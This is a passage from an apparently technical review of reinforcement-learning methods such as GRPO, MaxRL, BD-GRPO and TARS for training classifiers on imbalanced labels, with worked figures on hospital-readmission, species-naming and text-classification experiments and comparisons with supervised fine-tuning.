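If the model guesses evenly among $K$ labels, $p_g=1/K$. Suppose it reaches the correct answer by reasoning 20% of the time and guesses otherwise. With two labels, it is right 60% of the time, and only a third of its correct rollouts come from reasoning. With 50 labels, it is right about 22% of the time, and 93% of its correct rollouts come from reasoning.

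A correct answer gets the same reward whether it came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess, so a lucky guess also reinforces whatever unrelated argument came before it. Much of this effect cancels out over many notes, because the same argument for "yes" gets no reward when the patient did not return. This leaves noise and, on imbalanced data, a push toward the more common label.

GRPO's normalisation can amplify a lucky guess. Blind guessing on a four-option question would produce four correct rollouts out of 16 on average. A group with only one correct rollout has therefore done worse than chance, yet that rollout gets 3.87 times the advantage of a correct rollout in an evenly split group.

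The paper's alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct rollout the same advantage, however many others succeed, and scales the penalty on wrong rollouts so that the two sides balance. The main experiment used a model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on about 7,500 mathematics problems. SignBalance scored higher than GRPO on two multiple-choice tests, SAT questions (71.9% against 65.6%) and AQuA (35.4% against 29.5%). It scored lower on MATH-500 (53.6% against 56.6%), where the model has to write its own answer. Over eight tests, SignBalance averaged 36.6% and GRPO 34.2%. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a different set of tests, the gap shrank to one point.

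These results are weak evidence about classification. The training problems were not multiple-choice, so the experiment did not directly test training a model to choose from a small set of labels. The SAT scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test of 64 questions and a gain of only four correct answers. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps the division by the standard deviation, averaged 36.3%, almost as high as SignBalance. The analysis of guessing follows from the formula, but the experiments do not show how much guessing harms a real classifier.

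### Giving hard inputs more weight

Raising the chance of success on one input from 0.02 to 0.03 increases the log-likelihood, which cross-entropy training maximizes, as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.75 on another. The same change increases expected reward only as much as going from 0.50 to 0.51.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares the objectives by the weight each puts on the gradient of $p$. This weight is 1 for expected reward, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO and $1/p$ for maximum likelihood. At $p=0.02$, the weights are 1, 7.1 and 50.

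A model that reasons before answering cannot easily calculate $\log p$, because $p$ is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to the correct label. The paper's method, MaxRL, estimates the gradient from rollouts. It uses the fact that the gradient of $\log p$ equals the average gradient of the correct rollouts alone. MaxRL therefore divides the sum over correct rollouts by the number of correct rollouts, whereas ordinary expected-reward training divides it by the size of the group. With $N$ rollouts the weight is

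$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p},$$

where the numerator is the chance that at least one rollout succeeds. At $p=0.02$ and $N=16$ this is about 14, far short of 50, because 72% of the groups contain no success and MaxRL cannot learn from them either.

Tajwar and colleagues ran the clearest test on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They used an image classifier that does no reasoning, so they could also train it with exact cross-entropy. The reward was 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise. Expected-reward training made no meaningful progress even with 1,024 rollouts per image, while cross-entropy improved steadily and MaxRL with the same number of rollouts stayed close to it. A classifier that initially spread its guesses evenly over 1,000 classes would guess the right one at least once in 64% of groups of 1,024 rollouts. A lack of successes therefore probably doesn't fully explain the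 failure, and the low weight on rare successes also mattered. A language model usually starts with far better guesses than an untrained image classifier, so expected-reward training should put it at less of a disadvantage.

MaxRL also matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics tests with small language models, and it found at least one correct answer to more of the training problems. Given enough rollouts, its objective leads to the same policy as cross-entropy, and that policy distinguishes low-risk from higher-risk discharge notes. But on this imbalanced data, single answers sampled from the policy would be right for only 840 of the 1,000 notes, compared with 900 for a model that always outputs "no".

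Plyusov and colleagues look at a different problem, in which a group is mixed but misses the most useful correct answers. Suppose half the rollouts on a readmission note correctly end in "yes", but only one in twenty of all rollouts reaches that answer based on the unstable heart condition. Their formula gives the chance that a group is mixed but contains none of these rarer rollouts. It is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. Groups of two often produce no update, and groups of 32 usually include the rare reasoning. Medium-sized groups, which are common in practice, are the most likely to reinforce other ways of reaching "yes" without including the rare one.

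Their method, F-GRPO, multiplies GRPO's advantages by $(1-\hat p)^\gamma$, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct rollouts in the group, so that easy inputs count for less. On mathematics tests, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's chance of finding at least one correct answer in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. That measure would be useless for a yes-or-no task, since random guessing would almost always produce at least one correct answer.

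With rewards of 1 and 0, these methods differ only in how much weight they give each group's update. The table shows that weight for groups of 16, relative to a group with eight correct answers.

| Method | 1 correct | 8 correct | 15 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.23 | 1 | 0.23 |
| GRPO | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 |
| MaxRL | 1.88 | 1 | 0.13 |
| F-GRPO, $\gamma=1$ | 0.91 | 1 | 0.06 |
| SignBalance | 0.13 | 1 | 1.88 |

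In GRPO, the lone correct rollout in a hard group has a large advantage, but the group as a whole gets about half the weight of a balanced one. MaxRL gives the hard group 15 times the weight of the easy one, and SignBalance does the reverse.

Which method is better depends on where rare successes come from. If only one of the model's 16 answers to an open-ended mathematics problem is correct, the model has probably found a useful line of reasoning, and it makes sense to emphasise it, as MaxRL does. On a yes-or-no question, the one correct answer may be a guess. There is a case for each method on a rare class, because the class needs more weight but its few successes are less trustworthy.

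### Zero-variance groups and stalled training

Most of the evidence that missing signals slow real training comes from training on mathematics problems. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the Advantage Collapse Rate as the share of a batch's groups in which all rewards are the same. In the paper's GRPO runs on mathematics problems, this rate ranged from 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model to 45% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

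They then ran 245 configurations, combining five model sizes, seven difficulty levels and seven group sizes. The rate of zero-variance groups over the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.785 with final accuracy. The fitted line predicts a final accuracy of $51.4-29.6\times\text{rate}$, so ten percentage points more zero-variance groups went with about three points less accuracy. This does not show that the groups caused the loss, because larger models tended to have fewer zero-variance groups and would probably have scored higher anyway. The difficulty of the training problems could also affect both numbers. In these experiments, groups of six to eight used computation most efficiently, and larger groups brought diminishing gains.

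Stronger evidence comes from an intervention by He et al., who added imaginary rewards to zero-variance groups when calculating the mean and standard deviation. In an all-wrong group, the imaginary rewards are slightly positive, so every real rollout falls below the mean and becomes less likely. In an all-correct group, they are below 1, so every real rollout becomes more likely. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 58.6% to 63.2% when they changed only the all-wrong groups, to 60.8% with only the all-correct groups changed, and to 67.2% with both changed.

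However, the baseline in these experiments was poor. Training with GRPO lowered a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 86.3% to 65.3%. With the imaginary rewards, the model scored 69.7%, so they may have partly repaired a training setup that was damaging the model.

The method would work differently on a yes-or-no task, where making eight wrong "no" rollouts less likely would tend to make "yes" more likely. This would recover the information that GRPO discards. But on the discharge notes, most all-correct groups consist of "no" answers, and reinforcing those would push the model further toward the majority class. A developer might therefore want to apply the method only to all-wrong groups, but the mathematics results cannot show whether that would be better.

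### Hard examples that stay unlearned

Correct rollouts do not guarantee that a model will learn an example. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) followed mathematics problems that a model solved in fewer than 10% of attempts before training. It called a problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct rollout during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end.

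| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | No correct rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because a problem counts as learned or unlearnable only if three separate runs agreed. Many hard problems never produced a success, as expected from the group-signal formula. The unlearnable problems need another explanation, since the training runs filtered out zero-variance groups.

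Chen and colleagues tested whether correct rollouts were too scarce by giving every problem exactly one correct and seven wrong rollouts per update, reusing earlier successes where necessary. This slowed progress on the learnable problems and did not help the unlearnable ones. Training on the unlearnable problems alone with 64 rollouts each did not close the gap, and neither did SFT on correct solutions from another model. Loosening the clipping or removing the penalty for drifting from the reference model did not help either.

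The gradients of the unlearnable problems, meaning the parameter changes that would make their correct rollouts more likely, had little in common with those of other problems or with one another. Their correct rollouts also often contained incoherent or mistaken reasoning, which suggests that some of the successes were accidental. Progress on easier problems therefore did not carry over, and reinforcing the few successes did not teach the model a method it could reuse. Further training on a large body of text before reinforcement learning made the gradients of hard problems more similar to those of other problems, but adding more varied examples during reinforcement learning did not.

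A rare class could contain similar outliers, such as a patient who returned because of an unusual drug reaction. In classification, unlike in most mathematics problems, the input may also contain no evidence of the answer. If the note has no evidence of what happened later, no amount of training could reveal a general rule for predicting it.

### When outcome rewards improve the reasoning

A model trained with only an outcome reward can still learn to make useful judgments along the way. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether a worked solution to a mathematics problem was correct. The model reasoned about the solution, marked each step as valid or invalid, and then gave a verdict on the whole solution. The reward depended only on whether that verdict was right, so the task was yes-or-no classification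 with a right-or-wrong reward.

The models became better at finding the first faulty step, although the training data did not mark any steps. On ProcessBench, a test of this skill, one 4-billion-parameter model's F1 score rose from 63.8 to 77.7 and another's rose from 60.3 to 85.2. Each model trained on only 3,200 solutions.

Fan, Cong and colleagues derive a condition under which this has to happen. Let $D$ be the true verdict, $Y$ the true validity of the steps, $Z$ the model's written reasoning, and $R$ its internal representation of the input before it reasons. If the model's verdict is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

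$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side is how much the reasoning adds to the initial representation's information about the steps. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the verdict before reasoning. The second is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability $P_e$, and it is small when the verdicts are accurate. The third is how uncertain the verdict would still be if the validity of every step were known.

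The most important condition is that the input offers no shortcut. If the model can tell the verdict from a solution's length or style, the first term is close to zero and the reasoning need not contain anything about the steps. The model's verdicts must also be accurate and depend closely on the steps. Finally, the model must already be able to check solutions step by step, a practical condition that the formula does not include.

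Imbalanced data make the guarantee much weaker. At a base rate of 10%, the uncertainty about the label is at most 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for balanced labels. A model can use the base rate as a shortcut by answering "no" on every note. It is then wrong 10% of the time, so the second term is also 0.47 bits and the bound guarantees nothing. Even at an error rate of 5%, the bound guarantees at most 0.18 bits.

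In some experiments, the effect was also weak or temporary. On tasks where software agents used tools, success depended less directly on each step, and locating the first error improved by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. One older 7-billion-parameter model quickly got better at giving verdicts, but its ability to find faulty steps peaked early and then declined, apparently because it had found a shortcut. When a model labeled without reasoning, its answers hardly varied between rollouts, and its verdicts became 5.6 points less accurate, while those of the version that reasoned improved by 17.6 points.

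The bound describes what accurate reasoning must contain, but not whether training will produce it. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) studies that question in a simplified model that chooses one operation at each step and is rewarded only for the final answer. For each operation, the paper divides the chance of success when the model chooses it by the chance when the model does not. Training reinforces the operation if this ratio is above 1 and suppresses it if the ratio is below 1. If the correct operation has a clear enough advantage at every step, the model provably learns the whole sequence. Otherwise, training can settle on a worse sequence, even though the model can produce the correct one.

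With the discharge notes, a correct-label reward could discourage careful reading. Suppose the model is right 82% of the time when it weighs the evidence and gives the detector's answers, and 90% of the time when it skips this step and answers "no". The ratio is 0.91, so training would suppress the step. If weighing the evidence made the model right more than 90% of the time, the same reward would reinforce it.

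## Ablation experiments: changing one part of the training

An ablation experiment removes one part of a training method, keeps the rest the same, and compares the resulting models. If a model collapses only when that part is missing, the part was preventing the collapse, at least for that model and data. The comparison does not show how the part prevented it. It can also mislead if repeated runs of the same training method differ as much as the models being compared, or if either of two parts is enough to prevent collapse, because removing only one then changes little.

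Two studies provide most of the evidence on imbalanced classification. Zhou and colleagues changed which documents a text classifier learned from at each step. In *TARS*, Park, Kim and Ro changed how strongly an image classifier learned from each class.

### Balancing and filtering training batches

Zhou and colleagues built a system, EXTC, that handles three tasks with long inputs. It predicts readmission from discharge notes, predicts acceptance from peer reviews, and judges whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement. Before reinforcement learning, larger models wrote a rulebook for each task and used it to reason about the training examples. Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the reasoning that had led to correct labels. They repeated examples from the rarer classes so that every class appeared equally often.

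The table sets the peer-review rollout results given earlier beside those for the other two tasks, all from before reinforcement learning.

| Task | All eight wrong | Mixed | All eight right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 5.3% | 18.8% | 75.8% |
| Peer reviews | 8.6% | 21.9% | 69.5% |
| Readmission | 14.6% | 28.5% | 57.0% |

Readmission had the most mixed groups, yet it was the only task on which a model later collapsed.

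Their variant of GRPO, Balanced Dynamic GRPO (BD-GRPO), builds each batch in a fixed order. For readmission, a batch has 16 notes, and one training step goes like this:

1. Draw 48 notes from readmitted patients and 48 from other patients, six times as many as the batch needs.
2. Sample eight rollouts on each note, 768 in all.
3. Discard every note whose eight rollouts earned the same reward.
4. Keep the first eight remaining notes from each class. If a class has fewer than eight left, fill its places with random notes from that class.
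5. Apply the GRPO update to the 16 notes.

Filtering alone would not control the class mix. If the 96 notes came from the whole dataset and the same share of each class survived the filter, a batch of 16 would contain only three or four readmissions. If the batch were balanced but not filtered, one class might have six zero-variance groups among its eight notes and the other only two, so the classes would not have equal influence. When Zhou and colleagues trained without the filter, their models swung between overusing one label and overusing another.

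The ablation experiments compared BD-GRPO with two other versions, one with only filtering and one with only balancing. The table shows macro-F1 on the test data.

| | Contracts | Peer reviews | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the rarest class | 11% | 37% | 22% |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| BD-GRPO | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 |
| Without balancing | 0.857 | 0.823 | 0.586 |
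| Without filtering | 0.841 | 0.817 | 0.645 |

Without balancing, the readmission model was worse after reinforcement learning than before it, even though Zhou and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best macro-F1 on validation data. This is the collapsed model described earlier, which predicted readmission for only 6% of patients. On the other two tasks, balancing made almost no difference, although the rarest contract label covers only 11% of cases.

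One measure of explanation quality improved from 0.057 to 0.080 when the readmission model collapsed, so a developer watching only that measure would have missed the problem. The measure checks whether the patient's record supports each sentence of the reasoning, and sentences arguing that a patient will not return are easier to support.

Every score comes from a single training run. Zhou and colleagues tested whether adding each stage made a statistically significant difference, but they did not test the ablations. On readmission, the gain of 0.032 from reinforcement learning had a p-value of 0.024, so the loss of 0.066 without balancing is probably too large to be due to which patients happened to be in the test set. A different random seed in training might still have produced a different model. The gaps of 0.002 on peer reviews and 0.006 on contracts are too small to mean much.

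Removing the filter lowered the score by 0.007 to 0.010. The version without the filter also trained for 780 steps instead of 260 and had a tighter limit on how far an update could raise a token's probability, so the drop can't be attributed to the filter's removal alone. The filter's clearer benefit was speed, as BD-GRPO reached its best score three to five times sooner with it. On these tasks, then, zero-variance groups mainly wasted computation. No version left out both balancing and filtering, so the experiment does not show how plain GRPO would have performed, or whether the filter contributed to the collapse.

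### Why the readmission model collapsed

We can estimate from the published scores how each readmission model classified the 1,000 test patients, about 220 of whom were readmitted.

| | Patients flagged | Readmissions found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 235 | 94 | 73% |
| BD-GRPO | 175 | 87 | 78% |
| Without balancing | 60 | 40 | 80% |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 78% |

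The collapsed model was the most accurate. About two-thirds of the patients it flagged did return, compared with half for BD-GRPO and 40% before reinforcement learning. With equal rewards, flagging a patient raises the expected reward only if the risk of readmission is above 50%, and few discharge notes seem to indicate a risk that high. The run without balancing therefore probably did optimise its reward, which measured accuracy, even though the model ended up finding fewer than half as many readmissions as before. Its accuracy lead over BD-GRPO is only about 20 patients in one pair of runs, but its gain of six or seven points over the starting model is harder to attribute to chance.

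Weak evidence in the notes could also explain why the model collapsed on readmission but not on contracts, even though the contract label is rarer. A contract often contains a passage that answers the question, and a model that finds it can be confident in a rare label. Before reinforcement learning, the model's macro-F1 was 0.817 on contracts and 0.620 on readmission, and no method that Zhou and colleagues tried scored above 0.652 on readmission.

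This is an interpretation. Testing it would require varying the strength of the evidence while keeping the class sizes fixed, which Zhou and colleagues did not do. Their tasks also differ in other ways. The contract task has three labels instead of two, and every contract run included a small bonus for varied output, which the readmission runs did not have. That bonus could itself have held off a collapse.

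The threshold argument also does not fully explain the balanced run. Training on equal numbers of both classes should lower the decision threshold from 50% to about the base rate of 22%, making the model flag many patients who are unlikely to return. Yet BD-GRPO flagged fewer patients than the model before reinforcement learning, and half of those it flagged returned. The filter may be responsible, since BD-GRPO mostly balances the notes on which the model is still undecided. Choosing the checkpoint by macro-F1 may also have favoured a model that flags fewer patients.

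### Giving rare classes more weight

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text, on many classes instead of two or three. The model had to name 36 species of squirrel, 62 of damselfly and 200 of bird in photographs, and to locate and name 97 kinds of farm pest. It had no list of candidates and wrote its answer without reasoning first. For the squirrels, damselflies and birds, the reward was 1 for the exact name and 0 otherwise. For the pests, the reward also included partial credit for how well the model had located each insect.

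The training data were small and uneven. The squirrel set had 4,996 photographs, and its most common species had 91 times as many as its rarest. Park and colleagues counted a species as a tail class if it had fewer than 20 training images, or fewer than five for bird species.

Their method, Tailness-aware Advantage ReScaling (TARS), multiplies GRPO's advantages by a weight for each class. Let $n_c$ be the number of training images of class $c$, $\bar n$ the average number per class, and $e_c$ the share of the class's training images that the model gets wrong after SFT. The weight $w_c$ is

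$$t_c=\left(\frac{\bar n}{n_c}\,e_c\right)^{\gamma},\qquad w_c=\max\left(1,\ \frac{t_c}{\text{median of all } t}\right).$$

The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the weights differ, and Park and colleagues set it to 0.75 for naming species and 1 for pests. For pests, they calculate error rates from F1 instead of accuracy. Suppose the median squirrel species has 100 photographs and an error rate of 30%. A species with 10 photographs and an error rate of 50% then gets a weight of about 8.2. A species with 300 photographs and an error rate of 10% keeps a weight of 1, because the formula never reduces an advantage. TARS applies the weight after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the normalisation does not cancel it.

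The formula measures error on the same images that the model saw during SFT. If the model has memorised all 10 photographs of a rare species, the error rate is zero and the species gets no extra weight, even if the model would fail on a new photograph.

Park and colleagues tested TARS and plain GRPO after four kinds of SFT. The first used ordinary cross-entropy. The others used focal loss, which puts more weight on tokens the model predicts poorly; class reweighting, which increases the loss on rare classes; and class-balanced sampling, which draws every class equally often. Each cell below gives the tail-class score after SFT alone, then after SFT plus plain GRPO, then after SFT plus TARS. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for pests, where they are F1.

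| SFT method | Squirrels | Damselflies | Birds | Pests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.9 / 42.1 / 48.4 | 43.5 / 43.0 / 46.4 | 65.8 / 67.9 / 70.7 | 23.8 / 23.5 / 27.7 |
| Focal loss | 45.2 / 40.5 / 47.6 | 44.9 / 42.8 / 47.9 | 68.3 / 67.4 / 69.9 | 31.1 / 25.7 / 35.3 |
| Class reweighting | 45.2 / 43.6 / 49.2 | 44.9 / 43.0 / 48.3 | 69.2 / 67.0 / 72.0 | 28.4 / 35.9 / 39.0 |
| Balanced sampling | 54.8 / 53.2 / 60.3 | 43.5 / 44.9 / 51.7 | 73.9 / 72.6 / 76.0 | 37.3 / 37.2 / 40.8 |

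Some of these differences are tiny. *TARS* does not state the size of its test sets, but the squirrels and damselflies come from iNaturalist 2018, a public collection of wildlife photographs. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, lists 24,426 validation images for its 8,142 species, or three per species. That would give 108 test photographs of squirrels, 42 of them from tail species, and the published scores fit those numbers exactly. When plain GRPO follows ordinary SFT, the fall in tail accuracy from 42.9% to 42.1% is therefore one answer out of 126 over three training runs. In the same runs, GRPO gained seven correct answers on the more common species, so it helped those species without noticeably helping or harming the tail.

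The whole table is more convincing than any one cell. Plain GRPO lowered the tail score in 13 of the 16 combinations, and TARS scored above both SFT and plain GRPO in all 16. The 16 combinations are not independent tests, because each column reuses the same test images. Each score is an average over three seeds, and Park and colleagues do not report how much the scores varied between seeds.

Plain GRPO sometimes helped rare classes. For the birds, it raised tail accuracy from 65.8% to 67.9% after ordinary SFT, and for the pests, it raised F1 from 28.4 to 35.9 after class reweighting. In an extra experiment on plant diseases, it raised tail F1 from 18.2 to 20.4. The birds were the least imbalanced of the four main datasets, with 14 times as many photographs of the most common species as of the rarest. But Park and colleagues also used a learning rate for the birds that was one-fifth of the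 rate for the squirrels, so the milder imbalance may not be why GRPO helped. The plant-disease data were about as imbalanced as the damselfly data, where plain GRPO after the same kind of SFT did not help the tail classes.

The supervised stage mattered at least as much as the correction during reinforcement learning. On squirrels, SFT with balanced sampling reached 54.8% on the tail without any reinforcement learning, compared with 48.4% for ordinary SFT followed by TARS. Balanced SFT followed by TARS reached 60.3%. But plain GRPO after balanced SFT still lowered the tail score on three of the four datasets, much as the readmission model collapsed after its own balanced SFT.

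### Balanced sampling and other corrections

Park and colleagues also compared TARS with four other ways of changing GRPO. The simplest is to use class-balanced sampling during reinforcement learning, picking a class at random and then an image from that class. The other three come from work on related problems.

*DISCO Balances the Scales* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DISCO, a method for training data that mix several kinds of task, such as mathematics and film reviews. DISCO multiplies each reward by $\log(1+1/p_d)$, where $p_d$ is the share of training prompts from domain $d$, and divides it by the share of correct rollouts in the group. It then subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, because that would cancel both factors. The first factor is 0.85 for a domain with 75% of the data and 2.57 for one with 8.3%. Rewards in the rare domain therefore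 get about three times the weight, although the domain is nine times less frequent. With rewards of 1 and 0, the second factor weights easy and hard groups in the same proportions as MaxRL.

Their own ablation gave mixed results. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO averaged 46.2%. Neither factor alone improved on that, but using both raised the average to 47.8%. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every version scored within 0.3 points of plain GRPO.

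Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *QoQ-Med*, trained a model on many kinds of medical data with Domain-aware Relative Policy Optimization (DRPO). DRPO divides GRPO's advantages by $\sqrt{N}\mu$, where $N$ is the number of questions from a domain in the current batch and $\mu$ is their average reward, then does the same for clusters of questions with similar rewards within each domain. Small and difficult groups therefore count for more. Across eight kinds of medical image, the average F1 rose from 0.200 with GRPO to 0.286 with DRPO. The reward gave credit for marking the relevant part of the image as well as for the diagnosis.

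Balancing domains does not necessarily balance the diagnoses within them. On photographs of the retina, SFT, GRPO and DRPO without clusters all had an accuracy of 0.669 and an F1 of 0.083. Identical scores from different methods suggest that each model gave almost every photograph the same label. The full version of DRPO scored only slightly higher, at 0.670 and 0.088.

*DiVE-k* (Kumar, Sadhu and Nevatia, 2025) samples a model's guesses about an image and turns up to five of the most frequent ones into a multiple-choice question, adding the correct answer if it is missing. It drops images on which every guess was right. The method is meant to teach a model to tell similar categories apart, including categories absent from training, and it does not correct for how common a class is.

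For DISCO and DRPO, Park and colleagues treated each class as a domain. This may have put DRPO at a disadvantage. Their batches had only eight images, so most species appeared once or not at all, and counts within a batch were a poor way to distinguish rare species from common ones. The table shows tail and overall scores after the same ordinary SFT.

| Method | Squirrels | Damselflies | Birds | Pests |
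|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 42.9 / 57.4 | 43.5 / 57.0 | 65.8 / 78.2 | 23.8 / 48.9 |
| Plain GRPO | 42.1 / 59.3 | 43.0 / 57.0 | 67.9 / 79.2 | 23.5 / 49.8 |
| DiVE-k | 45.2 / 59.3 | 40.6 / 56.5 | 66.0 / 78.2 | 26.6 / 49.5 |
| DISCO | 43.7 / 60.5 | 44.9 / 58.1 | 68.5 / 79.0 | 26.3 / 48.2 |
| DRPO | 45.3 / 61.2 | 45.0 / 58.3 | 69.2 / 79.7 | 25.5 / 48.9 |
| Balanced sampling | 52.4 / 62.0 | 47.8 / 57.5 | 71.3 / 79.3 | 31.2 / 49.6 |
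| TARS | 48.4 / 62.7 | 46.4 / 59.0 | 70.7 / 79.9 | 27.7 / 50.7 |

On all four datasets, TARS had the best overall score and balanced sampling had the best tail score. The squirrel and damselfly test sets have three photographs per species, so their overall accuracy equals balanced accuracy and common species do not dominate it. The margins are narrow. On squirrels, TARS led balanced sampling by less than one of the 108 test photographs overall and trailed it by less than two of the 42 tail photographs. The sampling scores for squirrels and damselflies match whole numbers of correctly classified photographs in a single run, so they may not be averages over three seeds.

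Experiments in the appendix of *TARS* partly match the results above. With a newer 8-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO cut tail accuracy on squirrels from 52.4% to 45.2%. Balanced sampling raised it to 59.5% and TARS to 57.1%, but TARS again had higher overall accuracy (71.3% against 68.5%). On the plant diseases, TARS beat balanced sampling in both tail accuracy (24.0% against 22.0%) and overall accuracy (27.8% against 27.4%). Correcting for class frequency helped rare classes fairly consistently, but these results do not show which correction is better.

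Park and colleagues also tested variants of TARS on the squirrel data. Multiplying rarity by error gave better tail accuracy than using either alone or adding them. Updating the error rates after each pass through the data lowered tail accuracy from 48.4% to 46.8%, a difference of two answers in 126. When they let weights fall below 1, the classes with the lowest weights scored 0.6 points below SFT instead of 1.2 points above it, and the rarer or harder classes did worse too. This suggests that weakening the training signal for common classes did not help rare ones. They chose $\gamma$ using the same squirrel scores they report, so those scores may slightly overstate the benefit of TARS.

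Weighting has no effect when all rollouts in a group get the same reward, a limit that sampling partly avoids. The advantages in such a group are all zero, so multiplying them by 8.2 changes nothing. On squirrels, 59% of the tail cases gave both right and wrong rollouts after SFT, so TARS had nonzero advantages to amplify. It could not help with the remaining cases until the model began to produce both right and wrong answers on them.

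Balanced sampling gives the model more attempts at rare species. Over three passes through the squirrel data, it would draw each photograph of a species with 10 photographs about 42 times, instead of three. If the model names that species correctly in 2% of rollouts, the chance that at least one group of eight is mixed is 38% with three groups and nearly 100% with 42. This may be why balanced sampling did better on most of the tails. It also repeats the same few photographs many times, which makes them easier to memorise, and leaves fewer draws for the common species.

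## Comparisons with supervised training

A developer who has labelled examples can train on the labels directly with SFT, instead of using them only to check the model's answers. In the largest set of text comparisons, SFT beat GRPO whenever both started from the same model. Several other studies found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy when it followed SFT. Few of these comparisons change only the training signal, because the SFT model usually writes its label immediately, while the model trained with reinforcement learning reasons first.

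### Starting both methods from the same model

In *GTA*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on four datasets. SST-5 sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive". Emotion sorts tweets into six emotions, and BBC News sorts articles into five topics. The fourth, which the paper calls "Amazon", sorts requests to a voice assistant into 18 categories, such as alarms and weather. Each model trained for three or four passes through the data. GRPO used 16 rollouts per input, with one point for the right label and one for the right format. The cells give accuracy in percent for SFT, then plain GRPO, then GTA, the paper's combined method.

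| Dataset (training examples) | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 (8,544) | 60.7 / 58.6 / 61.6 | 61.7 / 59.3 / 62.0 | 59.9 / 56.3 / 61.2 |
| Voice requests (11,514) | 92.0 / 90.8 / 92.5 | 92.6 / 90.6 / 92.9 | 91.7 / 84.1 / 92.8 |
| Emotion (16,000) | 91.4 / 82.5 / 92.5 | 92.2 / 84.6 / 93.0 | 93.0 / 74.4 / 93.3 |
| BBC News (1,225) | 97.7 / 95.4 / 98.5 | 97.7 / 94.9 / 97.9 | 97.4 / 91.3 / 97.5 |

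Plain GRPO scored 1 to 19 points lower than SFT in all 12 comparisons, even though it sampled 16 answers per input and could reason before answering. The paper does not give class sizes, and its other metric, weighted F1, weights each class by its size. The results therefore cannot show whether GRPO's extra errors fell mainly on rare labels.

SST-5 shows why close classes are hard to learn from rewards. "Negative" and "very negative" differ only in degree, and the correct label depends on where the annotators drew the line. If a model habitually calls a scathing sentence "negative", all 16 rollouts may agree, and the model then learns nothing from that sentence under GRPO. SFT always gives the model the annotators' label, which reasoning cannot easily replace. Letting the untrained Qwen3-4B reason raised its accuracy by 2 to 10 points across the four datasets, while SFT without reasoning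 raised it by 16 to 41 points.

In GTA (guess, think, answer), the model writes a guess, then some reasoning, then a final answer. Cross-entropy trains the guess toward the correct label, and GRPO trains the rest of the response with the reward. When the two gradients conflict (their dot product is not positive), the update uses only the GRPO gradient. On the scathing sentence, cross-entropy can raise the probability of guessing "very negative" even if all 16 final answers are wrong. Once some guesses are right, the final answer can copy them, which gives GRPO correct answers to reinforce.

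An ablation on SST-5 supports this explanation. When Zeng and colleagues kept the three-part format but trained the guess by reward instead of supervision, Qwen2.5-3B scored 57.4%, slightly below plain GRPO. The benefit therefore came from supervising the guess, not from the format. SFT alone achieved most of GTA's improvement over GRPO, since GTA beat SFT by only 0.1 to 1.3 points.

In a longer SST-5 run with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO had not caught up with GTA after 10,000 steps, or about ten passes through the data. It was still improving slowly, so too little training might explain the gap. The longer run was not repeated on Emotion, where GRPO had been much further behind.

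An earlier comparison had the opposite result. In *Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning*, Somayajula, Hu and colleagues (2024) used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that estimates advantages with a second network instead of a group of rollouts. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on GLUE, a collection of tests that includes judging sentiment, grammar and paraphrases. On the classification tasks, a correct label earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an unreadable answer −1. PPO and SFT started from the same model and both used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. PPO took about 1.3 times as long as SFT. Its average score was 84.8, against 78.5 for SFT, on metrics that varied by task.

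The SFT models in this study look unusually weak. On SST-2, where the task is only to classify sentences as positive or negative, SFT scored 73.8%, below the model's 75.7% before training. BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter model from 2018, reached 93.5%, and PPO reached 96.4%. Without SST-2, PPO's average lead over SFT falls from 6.3 points to 4.3. According to the paper, SFT trained the model to predict the whole sequence, including the instructions and the input, so the label may have been a very small part of what the model learned to predict.

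Even so, the PPO results show that a right-or-wrong reward can train a good classifier without an SFT stage. The prompted model tended to favour certain labels before training, but Somayajula and colleagues saw no significant bias of this kind after PPO. They also tried GRPO on five of the tasks, where it averaged 84.9 and PPO averaged 84.6.

### Adding rewards after supervised training

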